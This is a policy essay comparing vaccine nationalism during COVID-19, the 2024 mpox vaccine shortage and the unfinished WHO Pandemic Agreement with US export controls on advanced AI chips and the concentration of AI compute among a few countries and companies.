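Surplus orders led to expired doses and also lengthened COVAX's wait, by four months on average in the queue example. Nobody seems to have simulated the harm from this delay. The result would depend on order books that companies have kept secret.

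India's export halt shows why the number of missing doses is a poor measure of lives lost. The halt left COVAX 190 million doses short by the end of June, close to the 200 million that would have met the 20% target. But Indians received most of those doses during or soon after a terrible wave, when, according to the Imperial model, vaccines saved more lives in lower-middle-income countries than anywhere else. The halt may have moved the benefit from one group of poor people to another without much reducing it.

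The evidence suggests that unequal vaccine distribution caused between 100,000 and a little over a million deaths in 2021. Most of the uncertainty comes from the fatality rate and from how many people would have accepted a vaccine. Hoarding in the narrow sense accounts for an unknown share of these deaths. Slow supply was a larger problem than unequal distribution or hoarding, because 87% of the deaths in Moore and colleagues' simulation still occur under perfectly equal sharing, many of them before any vaccine existed.

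### Whether sharing would have protected rich countries from variants

Advocates of sharing also appealed to self-interest. A virus mutates as it spreads, so unvaccinated populations might produce variants that reach the countries that kept the doses. Wagner, Saad-Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Vaccine nationalism and the dynamics and control of SARS-CoV-2*, tested this with a model of two regions, one of which controls the vaccine and decides what share to give the other. Ezekiel Emanuel, who had proposed the influenza-season standard for sharing, was a co-author. In the fuller version, infected travellers move between the regions, and heavy infection among people whose immunity has faded can make the virus more transmissible everywhere.

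When the two regions were alike, equal sharing produced the fewest total cases over five years and the fewest jumps in transmissibility. But if the virus evolved mainly in people whose immunity from infection had faded, the region with the vaccine had the fewest severe cases at home when it kept every dose, however many infected travellers arrived. This was no longer true if the virus evolved mainly in people whose immunity from vaccination had faded. Scientists did not know in 2021 which assumption was closer to the truth. The model leaves out age, so it cannot be used to estimate what a rich country would lose by sharing after it had protected its elderly.

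Scientists in southern Africa reported Omicron in November 2021, and it soon caused large waves in highly vaccinated countries. But it is unclear whether sharing vaccines would have prevented the new variants. Alpha was already spreading at the end of 2020, before any country had vaccinated many people, and Delta also emerged too early for sharing to have stopped it. Omicron appeared late enough for sharing to have mattered, but its origin is still disputed. One theory is that it evolved during a long infection in someone with a weakened immune system, a route that Wagner and colleagues say may be important for the virus's evolution. Lower infection rates would make such infections less likely, but they could still happen in a well-vaccinated country.

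Omicron also increased the value of the doses that rich countries had kept. In WHO's European region, about half of the people whose lives vaccines saved over the first two and a half years had received a first booster. Moore and colleagues underestimated the benefit of boosters because their simulation stopped at the end of 2021 and left out variants that escape immunity.

In the Imperial model, vaccines had averted 66 deaths for every 10,000 people in high-income countries by December 2021, and fewer than three in low-income ones. Rich countries were not entirely safe, but they were safe enough to reopen, so the slogan that nobody was safe until everybody was safe proved a poor prediction.

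### Whether sharing would have paid for itself

Economists also argued that sharing vaccines would pay for itself through trade. *COVID-19 and the Cost of Vaccine Nationalism* (Hafner, Yerushalmi and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that the research institute RAND Europe built in 2020, before any Western vaccine had been approved. People who fear infection spend less in shops, hotels and other places where they meet, so an unvaccinated country buys less from abroad. The model estimated that the world would lose $1.2 trillion a year if only the countries then developing vaccines had them, and $153 billion a year if only the poorest countries went without, compared with every country vaccinating enough people.

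Hafner and colleagues estimated that if only the poorest countries went without vaccines, high-income countries together with India, China and Russia would lose about $119 billion a year. Oxfam had estimated that vaccinating the poorest countries would cost $25 billion, so the return would be about $4.80 for every dollar spent, with a range of $1.90 to $12.60.

Çakmaklı, Demiralp and colleagues (2021), in *The Economic Case for Global Vaccinations*, got much larger estimates by also modelling supply. They linked infections to trade among 65 countries and 35 industries, so that sick workers or a lockdown in one country could leave factories in another without parts. Depending on the scenario, the countries with vaccines lost between $0.2 trillion and $2.6 trillion in 2021, or up to 49% of the global loss. They compared this with a cost of $27.2 billion for making and distributing vaccines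 worldwide.

The top of that range depends on the assumption that firms cannot switch suppliers or move workers during the year. Çakmaklı and colleagues acknowledged that this would amplify the losses but defended it as realistic in the very short run. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business group with an interest in open trade, funded the research. The revised abstract of *The Economic Case for Global Vaccinations* omits the 49% figure and gives upper and lower bounds that depend on how easily firms can replace their inputs.

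Some of what these economists described happened. Outbreaks closed factories in Vietnam and Malaysia in the summer of 2021, and buyers abroad ran short of clothing and computer chips. But demand for goods was also unusually strong that year, so it is hard to say how much of the shortage was due to missing vaccines. Rich economies grew quickly in 2021, but they might have grown faster with more vaccine sharing, so their growth does not refute either forecast.

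Highly vaccinated countries still had large waves and new restrictions in the winter of 2021, whereas Çakmaklı and colleagues' model assumes that a country's domestic losses disappear once it has the vaccine. Vaccinating the rest of the world would therefore probably have restored less trade than either they or RAND Europe expected. RAND Europe's headline figure of $1.2 trillion also assumes a more unequal rollout than the one that happened. Its $153 billion case is closer, because by December 2021 about half of the people in upper-middle-income countries and 30% in lower-middle-income countries had completed their vaccination.

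Even if the smaller figure is right, the return goes to rich countries as a group. According to RAND Europe's *COVID-19 and the cost of vaccine nationalism*, the European Union would lose about $40 billion a year if the poorest countries had no vaccine, and the United States about $16 billion. The European Union could have paid the whole $25 billion and had a net gain. The United States would have lost $9 billion by paying alone, and both would have gained most if somebody else had paid. Rich governments could accept every number in these studies and still wait for one another to pay, and COVAX was short of money in its first months.

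## Mpox in 2024 and the unfinished Pandemic Agreement

The next international vaccine shortage came in 2024, with mpox, a disease related to smallpox that spreads mainly through close contact. A new strain had emerged in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2023, and by mid-August 2024 the country had reported more than 15,600 cases and 537 deaths so far that year. Africa CDC, the African Union's disease control agency, declared a continental emergency on 13 August, and WHO declared an international one the next day.

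Unlike in 2020, a vaccine already existed. The Danish company Bavarian Nordic made it, and the United States, Canada and several European countries had stocks, bought first in case of a smallpox attack and then for their own mpox outbreaks in 2022. African countries had received almost none in 2022. Africa CDC now estimated that the continent needed 10 million doses.

The first doses of mpox vaccine, about 99,000 donated by the European Union, reached Kinshasa on 5 September, three weeks after WHO declared an international emergency. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had about 265,000 doses when it began vaccinating on 5 October. Spain promised 500,000, a fifth of its stock, and urged other EU members to give the same share of theirs.

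WHO worked through the interim Medical Countermeasures Network, a loose grouping of health agencies meant to serve until states agreed on a permanent arrangement. With Africa CDC, Gavi, UNICEF and CEPI, it set up a joint mechanism to pool and allocate mpox vaccine. On 6 November the mechanism assigned its first 899,000 doses to nine countries, with about 85% going to the Congo. This was an improvement on COVAX, which had started by giving each country doses in proportion to its population. Gavi also had money ready this time, in a fund created after COVID-19, and used it to order 500,000 doses in September.

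But the supply still depended on what richer states chose to give away, and on one main manufacturer. Three weeks was quick only when counted from the declaration. By then the new strain had been spreading for about a year, and the doses had been in storage for longer. Congolese regulators also contributed to the delay by authorising the vaccine only in June 2024. The vaccine was not approved for young children, who accounted for most of the deaths.

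Mpox does not fit well with the claim that emergency politics causes hoarding. In 2024, few leaders in Europe or North America described it as a threat to their nations' survival, yet governments kept most of their vaccine stock. Security thinking did play a part, because governments had built the stockpiles out of fear of a smallpox attack, but that explains why the doses existed and only indirectly why governments kept them.

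### The outbreaks of 2026

In late April 2026, passengers on the ship MV Hondius were linked to an outbreak of hantavirus, a family of viruses usually carried by rodents. On 17 May, WHO declared an international emergency over an outbreak of the Bundibugyo species of Ebola. The Independent Panel's *The events of 2026 show why the world cannot wait* (2026) calls the hantavirus outbreak "an early stress test for the international system".

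The outbreaks tested half the system at most. The established Ebola vaccine targets a different species of the virus, and no hantavirus vaccine is in wide use, so rich states had no useful stockpile to share or withhold. The outbreaks did test how quickly countries share samples and genetic data. The drug makers' international federation, IFPMA, saw a clear shift away from the open systems of earlier outbreaks (*Statement on PABS Instrument at the seventh meeting*, 2026). IFPMA has an interest in open access, but a government that expects little in return for its data does have a reason to withhold it.

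### What the Pandemic Agreement would require

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 to try to settle such questions before the next emergency. The People's Health Movement reports a vote of 124 to 0, with 11 abstentions. The abstainers included Russia, Iran, Israel and five EU members, according to Third World Network (2025), an advocacy group for developing countries. Some had not finished their domestic procedures, and others disagreed with the agreement's content.

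The central promise is in Article 12. Participating manufacturers would sign legally binding contracts with WHO. Once WHO determined that there was a pandemic emergency, the manufacturers would offer it quick access to part of their vaccines, treatments and tests for the disease, "targeting 20% of their real time production". They would donate at least 10% of production and reserve the rest of WHO's share at affordable prices, with some flexibility for each manufacturer's nature and capacity. WHO would distribute the products by public health risk and need. The treaty text, which "The World and Japan" Database (2025) reproduces, leaves four important questions open.

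States have yet to agree on the annex that is supposed to define who counts as a participating manufacturer. If the companies that sign make only half of the world's vaccine, WHO's target falls to 10% of world output and its guaranteed minimum to 5%.

The word "targeting" is another weakness, because only the 10% donation is a firm commitment and a company that delivered 12% could argue that it had aimed for 20%. WHO or someone else must also find the money for the reserved doses that are not donated, and COVAX's early difficulties were largely financial.

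The 20% applies only in a pandemic emergency, which is more serious than the international emergencies that WHO declared for mpox and Ebola. The disease must be spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and causing serious social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing all of these, and it must require rapid, coordinated international action. For a lesser emergency, the annex need only include "options regarding access". The mpox outbreak of 2024 would probably not have triggered the 20%.

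The best feature of the design is that it measures the share against real-time production. In 2021 COVAX had orders for fixed numbers of doses, so its deliveries depended on its place in the queue. A company that owes a share of each batch cannot fill every other order first. If its output falls short, all its customers receive proportionally fewer doses.

The agreement also deals with the conduct of states, but much more gently:

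| Problem in 2021 | Provision | Strength of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Rich buyers' orders came first | Manufacturers give WHO a share of production (Article 12) | Binding contract, for companies that take part |
| Governments bought only for themselves | Set aside part of national purchases for other countries (Article 14) | "shall consider" |
| Secret purchase contracts | Publish the relevant terms (Article 14) | "shall endeavour, as appropriate" |
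| Export restrictions | Keep emergency trade measures targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary (Article 14) | "recognize the importance" |
| Surplus national stocks | Avoid holding unnecessarily more than the country expects to need (Article 14) | "should avoid" |
| Earmarked doses close to expiry | Donate unearmarked doses with enough shelf life and supplies (Article 14) | "shall endeavour", whenever possible |

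The last row closely follows the complaints that African bodies and COVAX made in November 2021. The provision on exports is the weakest, because a government that considers its own export ban proportionate would not violate it. The European Commission could have said in good faith that its 2021 mechanism met all four conditions.

The production share was one of the developing countries' main requests, according to *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025). They did less well on technology transfer, which some states wanted to be voluntary while others wanted stronger obligations. This was the final dispute of the talks, and it kept negotiators at work for more than 24 hours on the last day. The treaty refers to transfer "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as willingly undertaken, so a company can refuse.

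None of this is in force. States can sign only after WHO's members adopt the annex, and the agreement takes effect after 60 ratifications (PAHO, *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement*, 2025). The resolution adopting the agreement (WHO, 2025) urges states to follow the relevant provisions "promptly, on a voluntary basis" if a pandemic comes first, and sharing among COVAX's members was also voluntary.

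### The deadlock over the annex

The missing annex concerns pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), the proposed exchange of pathogen samples and genetic data for a share of the products that companies develop from them. States have agreed that the two sides of the exchange are "on an equal footing", but they disagree about who must sign a contract and when.

Many developing countries want users to accept obligations before they receive samples or data. Buder's *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026) reports that more than 80 states submitted draft standard contracts in December 2025. Most were from Africa or the Group for Equity, an alliance that includes Brazil, China, India and Indonesia. The African group also proposes a "federated" system, in which national and regional institutions keep control of their own samples and raw data. South Centre, an intergovernmental think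 tank of developing countries, argues in *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026) that states should have to share only once a minimum number of manufacturers have joined.

Developing countries want binding contracts with drug companies because of their experience with COVID-19. They regard the promises of 2020 as worthless because nobody could enforce them, and they have little leverage once a product exists. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reported that nearly all the regional blocs that spoke when talks resumed on 14 September 2026 agreed on this. Pakistan's delegate said that "voluntary contributions or goodwill assistance" could not replace the link between access and benefits. Indonesia's delegate objected to the EU's description of this as a "transactional approach", saying there was nothing unusual about wanting to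 know what each side had committed to.

The EU and other industrialised countries are open to some contracts. Buder reports that the EU's "hybrid" proposal includes binding ones, along with a network of laboratories under WHO and identifiers for tracing each sample. These countries object to imposing full obligations on every user from the earliest stage of research, whatever the purpose. They argue this would slow science, burden small companies and drive researchers to get their data elsewhere.

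This position also rests on the experience of COVID-19. In early January 2020 Chinese scientists posted the genome of the new virus on a public database, and companies began designing vaccines from it. In KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'*, an NPR report, David Reddy, the head of IFPMA, says this early access "worked incredibly well". IFPMA (2025) asks negotiators to preserve rapid access to pathogens while fixing the unequal rollout. In other submissions IFPMA has asked for flexibility in how companies meet their commitments and for no stacking of obligations under different laws. It also points out that the treaty's production shares reflect its members' own earlier offers.

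Manufacturers also have doubts about money. WHO's chief scientist, Sylvie Briand, told reporters in April 2026 that some countries ask whether companies will contribute "without a guarantee of return on investment", according to RTÉ. The 2021 prices give a rough idea of the cost. A company that sold 100 Pfizer doses to high-income countries at $20.67 each would earn $2,067. If it instead donated 10 and sold 10 to WHO at the low-income price of $7, it would earn about $1,724, or 17% less. To make up the difference, it would need to charge the other buyers about $25 a dose, slightly less than Moderna was charging them. The cost is substantial but hardly prohibitive, and this is an upper estimate because companies sold some doses cheaply to poorer countries anyway.

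Both sides draw a correct but incomplete lesson from 2020 and 2021. Open data helped scientists make a vaccine quickly, and poor countries had to wait for it because they had no enforceable claim to doses. The two lessons conflict only if a claim cannot be enforced without controlling the data.

In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026), James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, argues that access to a pathogen is poor leverage because companies can usually find it elsewhere, and that it may be impractical to prove which sample or sequence a company used. He would instead leave the data open and enforce sharing when a company seeks approval to sell its product. Sangeeta Shashikant of Third World Network told NPR that this comes too late, because a company that has promised nothing could "just say no" when WHO approaches it years later.

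Her objection is strong if approval depends on a separate negotiation with WHO, but weaker if national law already makes a signed contract a condition of sale. In that case, the main difficulty is whether governments would enforce the condition. British and American regulators would very likely have approved a working vaccine in December 2020 even if Pfizer had not signed with WHO. The developing countries' plan has a similar weakness, because a state that withholds data on a dangerous virus also delays the vaccine its own people need. Love's version would probably be easier to enforce between pandemics, when a regulator could require the signature before approving the company's other products.

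Voluntary participation is harder to defend. Third World Network complains that the EU's approach would let manufacturers use the system's materials and data without signing anything. A company that signed would give up a fifth of its output while a competitor used the same genome and kept all of its own. Without some penalty for staying out, companies would have good reason to wait for others to sign, much as governments waited for others to pay into COVAX.

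An older model is the framework for pandemic influenza that WHO's members agreed on in 2011, after the failure of 2009. Under it, countries supply virus samples and manufacturers promise WHO part of their future pandemic vaccine. Companies did sign, so contracts of this kind are possible. But no influenza pandemic has occurred since, so nobody knows whether a government would let the doses leave the country.

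Progress on the annex has been slow. In March 2026 the African region rejected a draft (Health Policy Watch, *Tense start to final pandemic agreement talks*), and later that month negotiators had fully agreed on only part of one paragraph. Some observers suggested putting the annex to a vote (Cullinan 2026, *Talks deadlock*). A vote might produce a text but could not make the states with large drug industries ratify it. The EU had hoped to finish by the Assembly in May (EEAS, *WHA79*). Members instead extended the talks by a year and asked negotiators to develop legally binding contracts.

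In September negotiators were still working on how to define a pathogen with pandemic potential, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). Another two-week round ended on 13 November without a text, though the co-chairs reported significant progress on both access and benefits. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) lists three more rounds, in January, February and March. The target is now the May 2027 Assembly (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

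The United States is no longer taking part in the negotiations. In January 2025 President Trump ordered its withdrawal from WHO, and the American government dates its departure to 22 January 2026, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (Rebel News, 2026), which is hostile to the treaty. The United States also rejected the 2024 changes to WHO's health regulations, which created the category of pandemic emergency that triggers the 20% share. It is now signing agreements with individual countries, some of which trade pathogen data for health aid. Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute, speaking to NPR, compared these agreements to termites in the wood of a house still under construction. A country that already receives aid for its data has less reason to hold out for a share of vaccines, and an American company may be able to get the data without dealing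 with WHO.

### Whether a fixed share would have survived 2021

By the end of 2021, plants in Europe, India and the United States had made about 5.1 billion vaccine doses. If every manufacturer had signed an Article 12 contract in 2019, WHO's 20% share would have been about 1 billion doses, and the guaranteed 10% about 500 million. COVAX shipped 957 million doses in 2021, so even with full compliance the share would have added few doses from these plants and would not have met COVAX's target of 2 billion. The main benefit would have been earlier delivery, since a fifth of the early American supply alone would have roughly doubled what COVAX had delivered by late April.

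Compliance would have depended on where the plants were, and India is the clearest example of failure. COVAX already had a contract with the Serum Institute, but it did not help when the government stopped granting export licences. A contract between WHO and a company likewise cannot bind the state that controls the border. India might have tolerated a 20% share more easily, since it comes to about 22 million doses a month at the company's average output, compared with the 50 million COVAX expected in April. Because WHO would have distributed doses by need, it might also have assigned much of April's share to India. The dispute would then have come in the summer, when infections had fallen but exports were still blocked.

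The US government would have had priority over WHO for the first doses from American plants, and the Defense Production Act would have protected the companies from any claim by WHO over the delay. But WHO's share applies to a manufacturer's total production, so a company with factories in both the United States and Europe could have supplied WHO from Europe. Supplying WHO's share of American and European production entirely from European plants would have taken about 700 million doses, or 28% of what those plants made.

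Europe could have done this over the whole year, because it exported well over half of its production and exempted COVAX from its export rules. It is less clear that it could have done so in early 2021, because AstraZeneca was already falling far short on its deliveries to the EU. The COVAX exemption had little effect on EU supply at the time because COVAX was getting its doses mainly from India. If a fifth of every European batch had been going to WHO in February, while older Europeans were still unvaccinated, the Commission would have been under heavy pressure to end the exemption, and nothing in Article 14 would have prevented it from doing so.

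## AI chips: export controls and the fear of compute hoarding

A contract with a manufacturer is worth little if the country where the factory is located blocks exports, and AI has the same problem. Compute depends mainly on chips designed by American companies, above all Nvidia. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), began restricting sales of the most advanced chips to China. It has widened the controls since then "in fits and starts", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). By late 2026 they also covered buyers in Singapore and Brazil, which the United States does not regard as rivals.

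### Why compute is scarce

A few companies control each step of AI chip production. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the leading chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and three companies supply the specialised memory. A new chip factory takes years to build. Data centres also need electricity, and already use 20% of Ireland's. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026) reports that some cities have halted new data centres until 2028. A shortage of one input leaves the others idle, as happened with bioreactor bags in vaccine production.

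Every answer from an AI model uses some compute, so a country with little of it must serve fewer users or rent capacity abroad. Training a new model takes far more compute at once. Suppose that training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days. With 50,000 chips the same job takes 200 days, if the chips lose no time waiting for one another. India's government funds access to a public pool of about 18,000 chips, which would take a year and a half to do the same job, and by then competitors would probably have released a better model.

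### Who has it

The United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). That leaves about 5% for everyone else. These figures are rough because companies do not publish full inventories of their chips, and the memo's case for middle powers pooling their resources is stronger if compute is concentrated. But Brookings describes similar concentration, with only 32 countries hosting data centres specialised for AI, and Africa and Latin America together having 3% of the world's capacity. About 75% of the data-centre capacity under construction in September 2025 was in the United States, so the American share is unlikely to fall soon.

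Compute is more concentrated than vaccines were at the worst point of 2021, when 16% of the world's people had access to 60% of the supply. The United States, where much of the compute is located, has about 4% of the world's people. The comparison exaggerates the inequality, though, because a dose protects only the person who receives it, while American data centres serve customers all over the world.

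A country can also host a lot of compute without having much use of it. Malaysia has more AI capacity in operation than any of its neighbours, but its second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said that the largest cloud companies there are mostly Western and use the capacity mainly for their own needs (The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*). Where chips are, who owns them and who may use them are separate questions.

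### The AI Diffusion rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion rule in January 2025, in its last days in office. Its security aims were to stop China from obtaining chips through third countries and to keep the most powerful AI systems in the United States and countries it trusted. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Japan and Germany, could buy freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. About 120 countries in between, among them India, Israel, Singapore, Poland and Portugal, each had a cap of roughly 50,000 H100-class chips through 2027.

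The caps did not vary with population, so India could have imported one chip for every 29,000 people and Portugal one for every 210. Smaller orders, up to about 1,700 chips a year per buyer, did not count against the cap, and approved data-centre companies had separate, larger allowances. A government could raise its cap by signing a security agreement with Washington. The rule would therefore have slowed large national projects much more than universities or hospitals.

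One provision came close to reserving compute for Americans. An American cloud company that wanted general permission to build abroad had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster mentions protests from industry and from American partners and allies, and BIS complained that the rule relegated dozens of countries to second-tier status. The companies' objections probably had more influence. Nvidia earns money by selling chips abroad, whereas a vaccine maker in early 2021 could sell every dose it made to rich countries.

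For the next year and a half, American policy leaned towards exporting AI technology. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026) lists chip deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in May 2025, then a government programme to promote exports of complete American AI systems, and in December the approval of some advanced chip sales to China itself. These steps suggest that the government was not trying to keep compute at home.

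### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but they could rent time on them in data centres elsewhere. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as companies there built data centres to serve China. BIS returned to restrictions with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It said in its press release (BIS 2026) that the rule was meant to stop companies from using such arrangements to get around the existing limits on shipments.

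The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. This measure of computing power is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives 16,000 units, so the limit equals about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the same figure from the news site TechCrunch. The training run in the example would take 750 chips more than 36 years, but a Chinese company could still use that many to run a finished model for its customers.

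This part of the rule targets rivals, but another part requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer's clients are. BIS cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". About 45 countries now face such a requirement, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and BIS can add more. In the five new countries, buyers with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt from the requirement if they report their purchases.

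The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* says the rules create a "two-tier operating environment", in which Amazon, Microsoft and Google can import chips to Singapore without a licence but their local competitors need one. Singapore's government is asking Washington for "trusted access" for its own companies. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, said that telecoms firms, research institutes and national AI projects wanting their own chips would be among those affected, and that he expected new projects to be delayed by months. Lenders will not finance a data centre without knowing when its chips will arrive.

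The economic damage may still be small. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, thinks Malaysia has the most to lose in South-East Asia, but estimates that the worst case would cut the country's growth by 0.19 percentage points in 2027. That case assumes that data centres are disrupted for six months and a quarter of the capacity under construction is postponed. Malaysia's economy grew by 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026.

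The European vaccine mechanism of 2021 exempted the poorer countries that COVAX supported, while the American rule exempts American-owned buyers. Some of the poorest countries, including the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Central African Republic, Haiti and Afghanistan, are even in the most restricted group because the United States restricts arms sales to them (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). A Congolese company seeking to rent a large amount of compute would face the same limit as a Chinese one. The harm is mostly theoretical today, since few companies in these countries could afford 750 advanced AI chips. It would matter more if compute became a basic need like electricity and the list stayed the same.

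### How far this is emergency politics

American politicians present chips as a security issue. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, the committee chairman, Tim Scott, opened by saying that "our national security was jeopardized" (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Nvidia of putting that security at risk for profit. The hearing followed reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, had channelled chips to China. The company says its business was lawful.

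The procedure also fits securitization theory in one respect. BIS had earlier advised that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power, and it had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the agency has now claimed this authority without the bill. The rule took effect before the public could comment on it, and BIS maintains that some of what the rule prohibits was already illegal. But lawyers had long been waiting for such a rule, so the Megaspeed reports may have hastened it without causing it.

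National security is also used to argue for exports. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the same hearing that winning the global AI competition was "imperative for our national security", and concluded that the world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Nvidia had a commercial interest in exporting its chips.

Congress may soon go further than BIS. In early December 2026, leaders of both chambers agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Neither chamber had yet voted on the final package.

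| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on countries that are not rivals |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion rule | Published January 2025, never enforced, formally withdrawn November 2026 | Chip caps for about 120 countries |
| GAIN AI Act | Dropped from the 2025 defence bill | Little direct effect; American buyers would have come before Chinese ones |
| Remote-access rule | In force since 19 November 2026 | Licences for most buyers in five more countries, unless American-owned |
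| AI Overwatch Act | Attached to the 2026 defence bill | Limits on renting chips to Chinese AI companies; its main target is sales to China |
| Chip Security Act | Attached to the 2026 defence bill | Location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Attached to the 2026 defence bill | Pressure on Dutch and Japanese toolmakers to follow American limits on China |

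### Denying, reserving and buying ahead

People use the word "hoarding" for three kinds of conduct with different motives and victims. A state may deny chips to a rival, a state may reserve supply for its own people and companies, or a company may buy more chips than it needs now because it expects to profit from them later.

The best-documented restriction on access to AI chips is the United States' refusal, since 2022, to let China buy its best ones. Both parties in Congress want to withhold more. This is not quite hoarding, because the government does not keep the chips for later use and lets Nvidia sell them to other customers. The policy has also wavered. After December 2025 Chinese customers could apply for the H200, which is one generation behind the Blackwell chips that the United States still withholds, though Nvidia said in late 2026 that it had stopped selling them the H200. For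 part of 2026 the United States was approving fairly advanced chips for China while preparing new obstacles for Singapore.

Reserving supply most resembles vaccine nationalism, but it has been proposed more often than carried out. The GAIN AI Act of 2025, sponsored by Senator Jim Banks, would have given American companies first refusal on AI chips bound for China. Like a priority order for vaccines, it would have put domestic buyers ahead of foreign ones, but only those in China. Nvidia lobbied against it with the support of the White House, and Congress removed it from that year's defence bill. A year later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that America should always have the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. Banks reminded him that he had called the bill "detrimental" to the United States.

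Companies' advance purchases have probably taken more chips off the market than any government reservation. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, 77% more than the year before. Much of this money goes to data centres and the chips in them. In October 2025 OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix aimed at up to 900,000 wafers of memory chips a month, about two-fifths of world output according to press reports. Two months later Micron, the other large memory maker, said it would stop selling memory to consumers so that it could supply bigger customers. Memory prices rose steeply that winter, including for makers of phones and laptops.

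Some of these purchases count as hoarding in the strict sense. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that his problem was a lack of powered buildings and that he might have chips in inventory that he could not plug in. He evidently did not want idle chips, much as Canada did not want expired vaccine, but in both cases buyers further back in the queue still went short.

As with vaccines, whether buying ahead harms later buyers in the long run depends on how much extra production the early purchases fund. Chipmakers are expanding quickly, but a new factory takes a few years to start producing, so the early harm could last longer than it did for vaccines.

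### Who fears hoarding, and the replies

The fear is strongest in countries that have some capacity but depend on the United States for more. The Paris Peace Forum memo, by research institutes in Canada and Europe, warns that states must either adopt foreign AI systems, "risking dependency and coercion", or fall behind. It also lists "compute monopolies" among the reasons to act soon. Brookings focuses more on the poorest countries and warns that the gap could "harden into structural inequality".

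Chinese institutions make a related complaint. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh et al., 2025), a report for the World Internet Conference, criticises "export controls and technological blockades" as the product of a zero-sum mindset. Its contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and ZTE, which would all gain from looser controls. The report also says the controls have not effectively restricted the spread of AI. If so, they can hardly have caused a severe shortage of it.

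Defenders of the controls reply that they target military rivals. This is fair for China and partly fair for its neighbours. Hendrichs notes that most reported cases of chips or computing power reaching Chinese companies over the past two years passed through South-East Asia. Unlike a surplus vaccine dose, a diverted chip could help an opponent's army. But the risk of diversion does not explain why an American-owned buyer in Singapore needs no licence while a Singaporean hospital group would. BIS may find American companies easier to check and punish. The exemption also gives them an advantage over local competitors, whatever the motive.

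Another reply is that the shortage will pass as supply grows, as it did for vaccines in 2022. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall opinion column by a former congressman who opposes new controls, reports that China's Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. He recalls that after Congress, with his vote, put satellites under arms-export rules in 1998, foreign manufacturers began to sell satellites without American parts. Rival suppliers may well limit how long the United States can control access. But Huawei shipped those chips within China, so they have not yet added to the supply in Africa or Brazil.

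Demand for AI chips also differs from demand for vaccines. A person needed two or three doses, so demand fell once enough people had them. A company that has trained one model usually wants to train a larger one, with no obvious point at which it has enough compute. Chips could stay scarce even if production doubled every year.

The most practical reply is that a country can rent compute instead of owning it. Hendrichs says that companies renting from American cloud providers are less affected by the November rule, and renting spares a poor country the cost of the building and the power plant. This is a good answer for most users who want to run AI systems, but it is weaker as protection against being cut off. The owner of a data centre can end a customer's access in an afternoon, whereas a country owns the vaccine doses it has received.

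Even owning the chips gives less independence than owning vaccine. Canada did not need American permission to decide whom to vaccinate with its Pfizer doses. The November rule, however, covers chips already installed abroad, and an operator who starts using them to provide large amounts of compute to Chinese companies needs American permission to continue, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

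### What has happened and what is still a forecast

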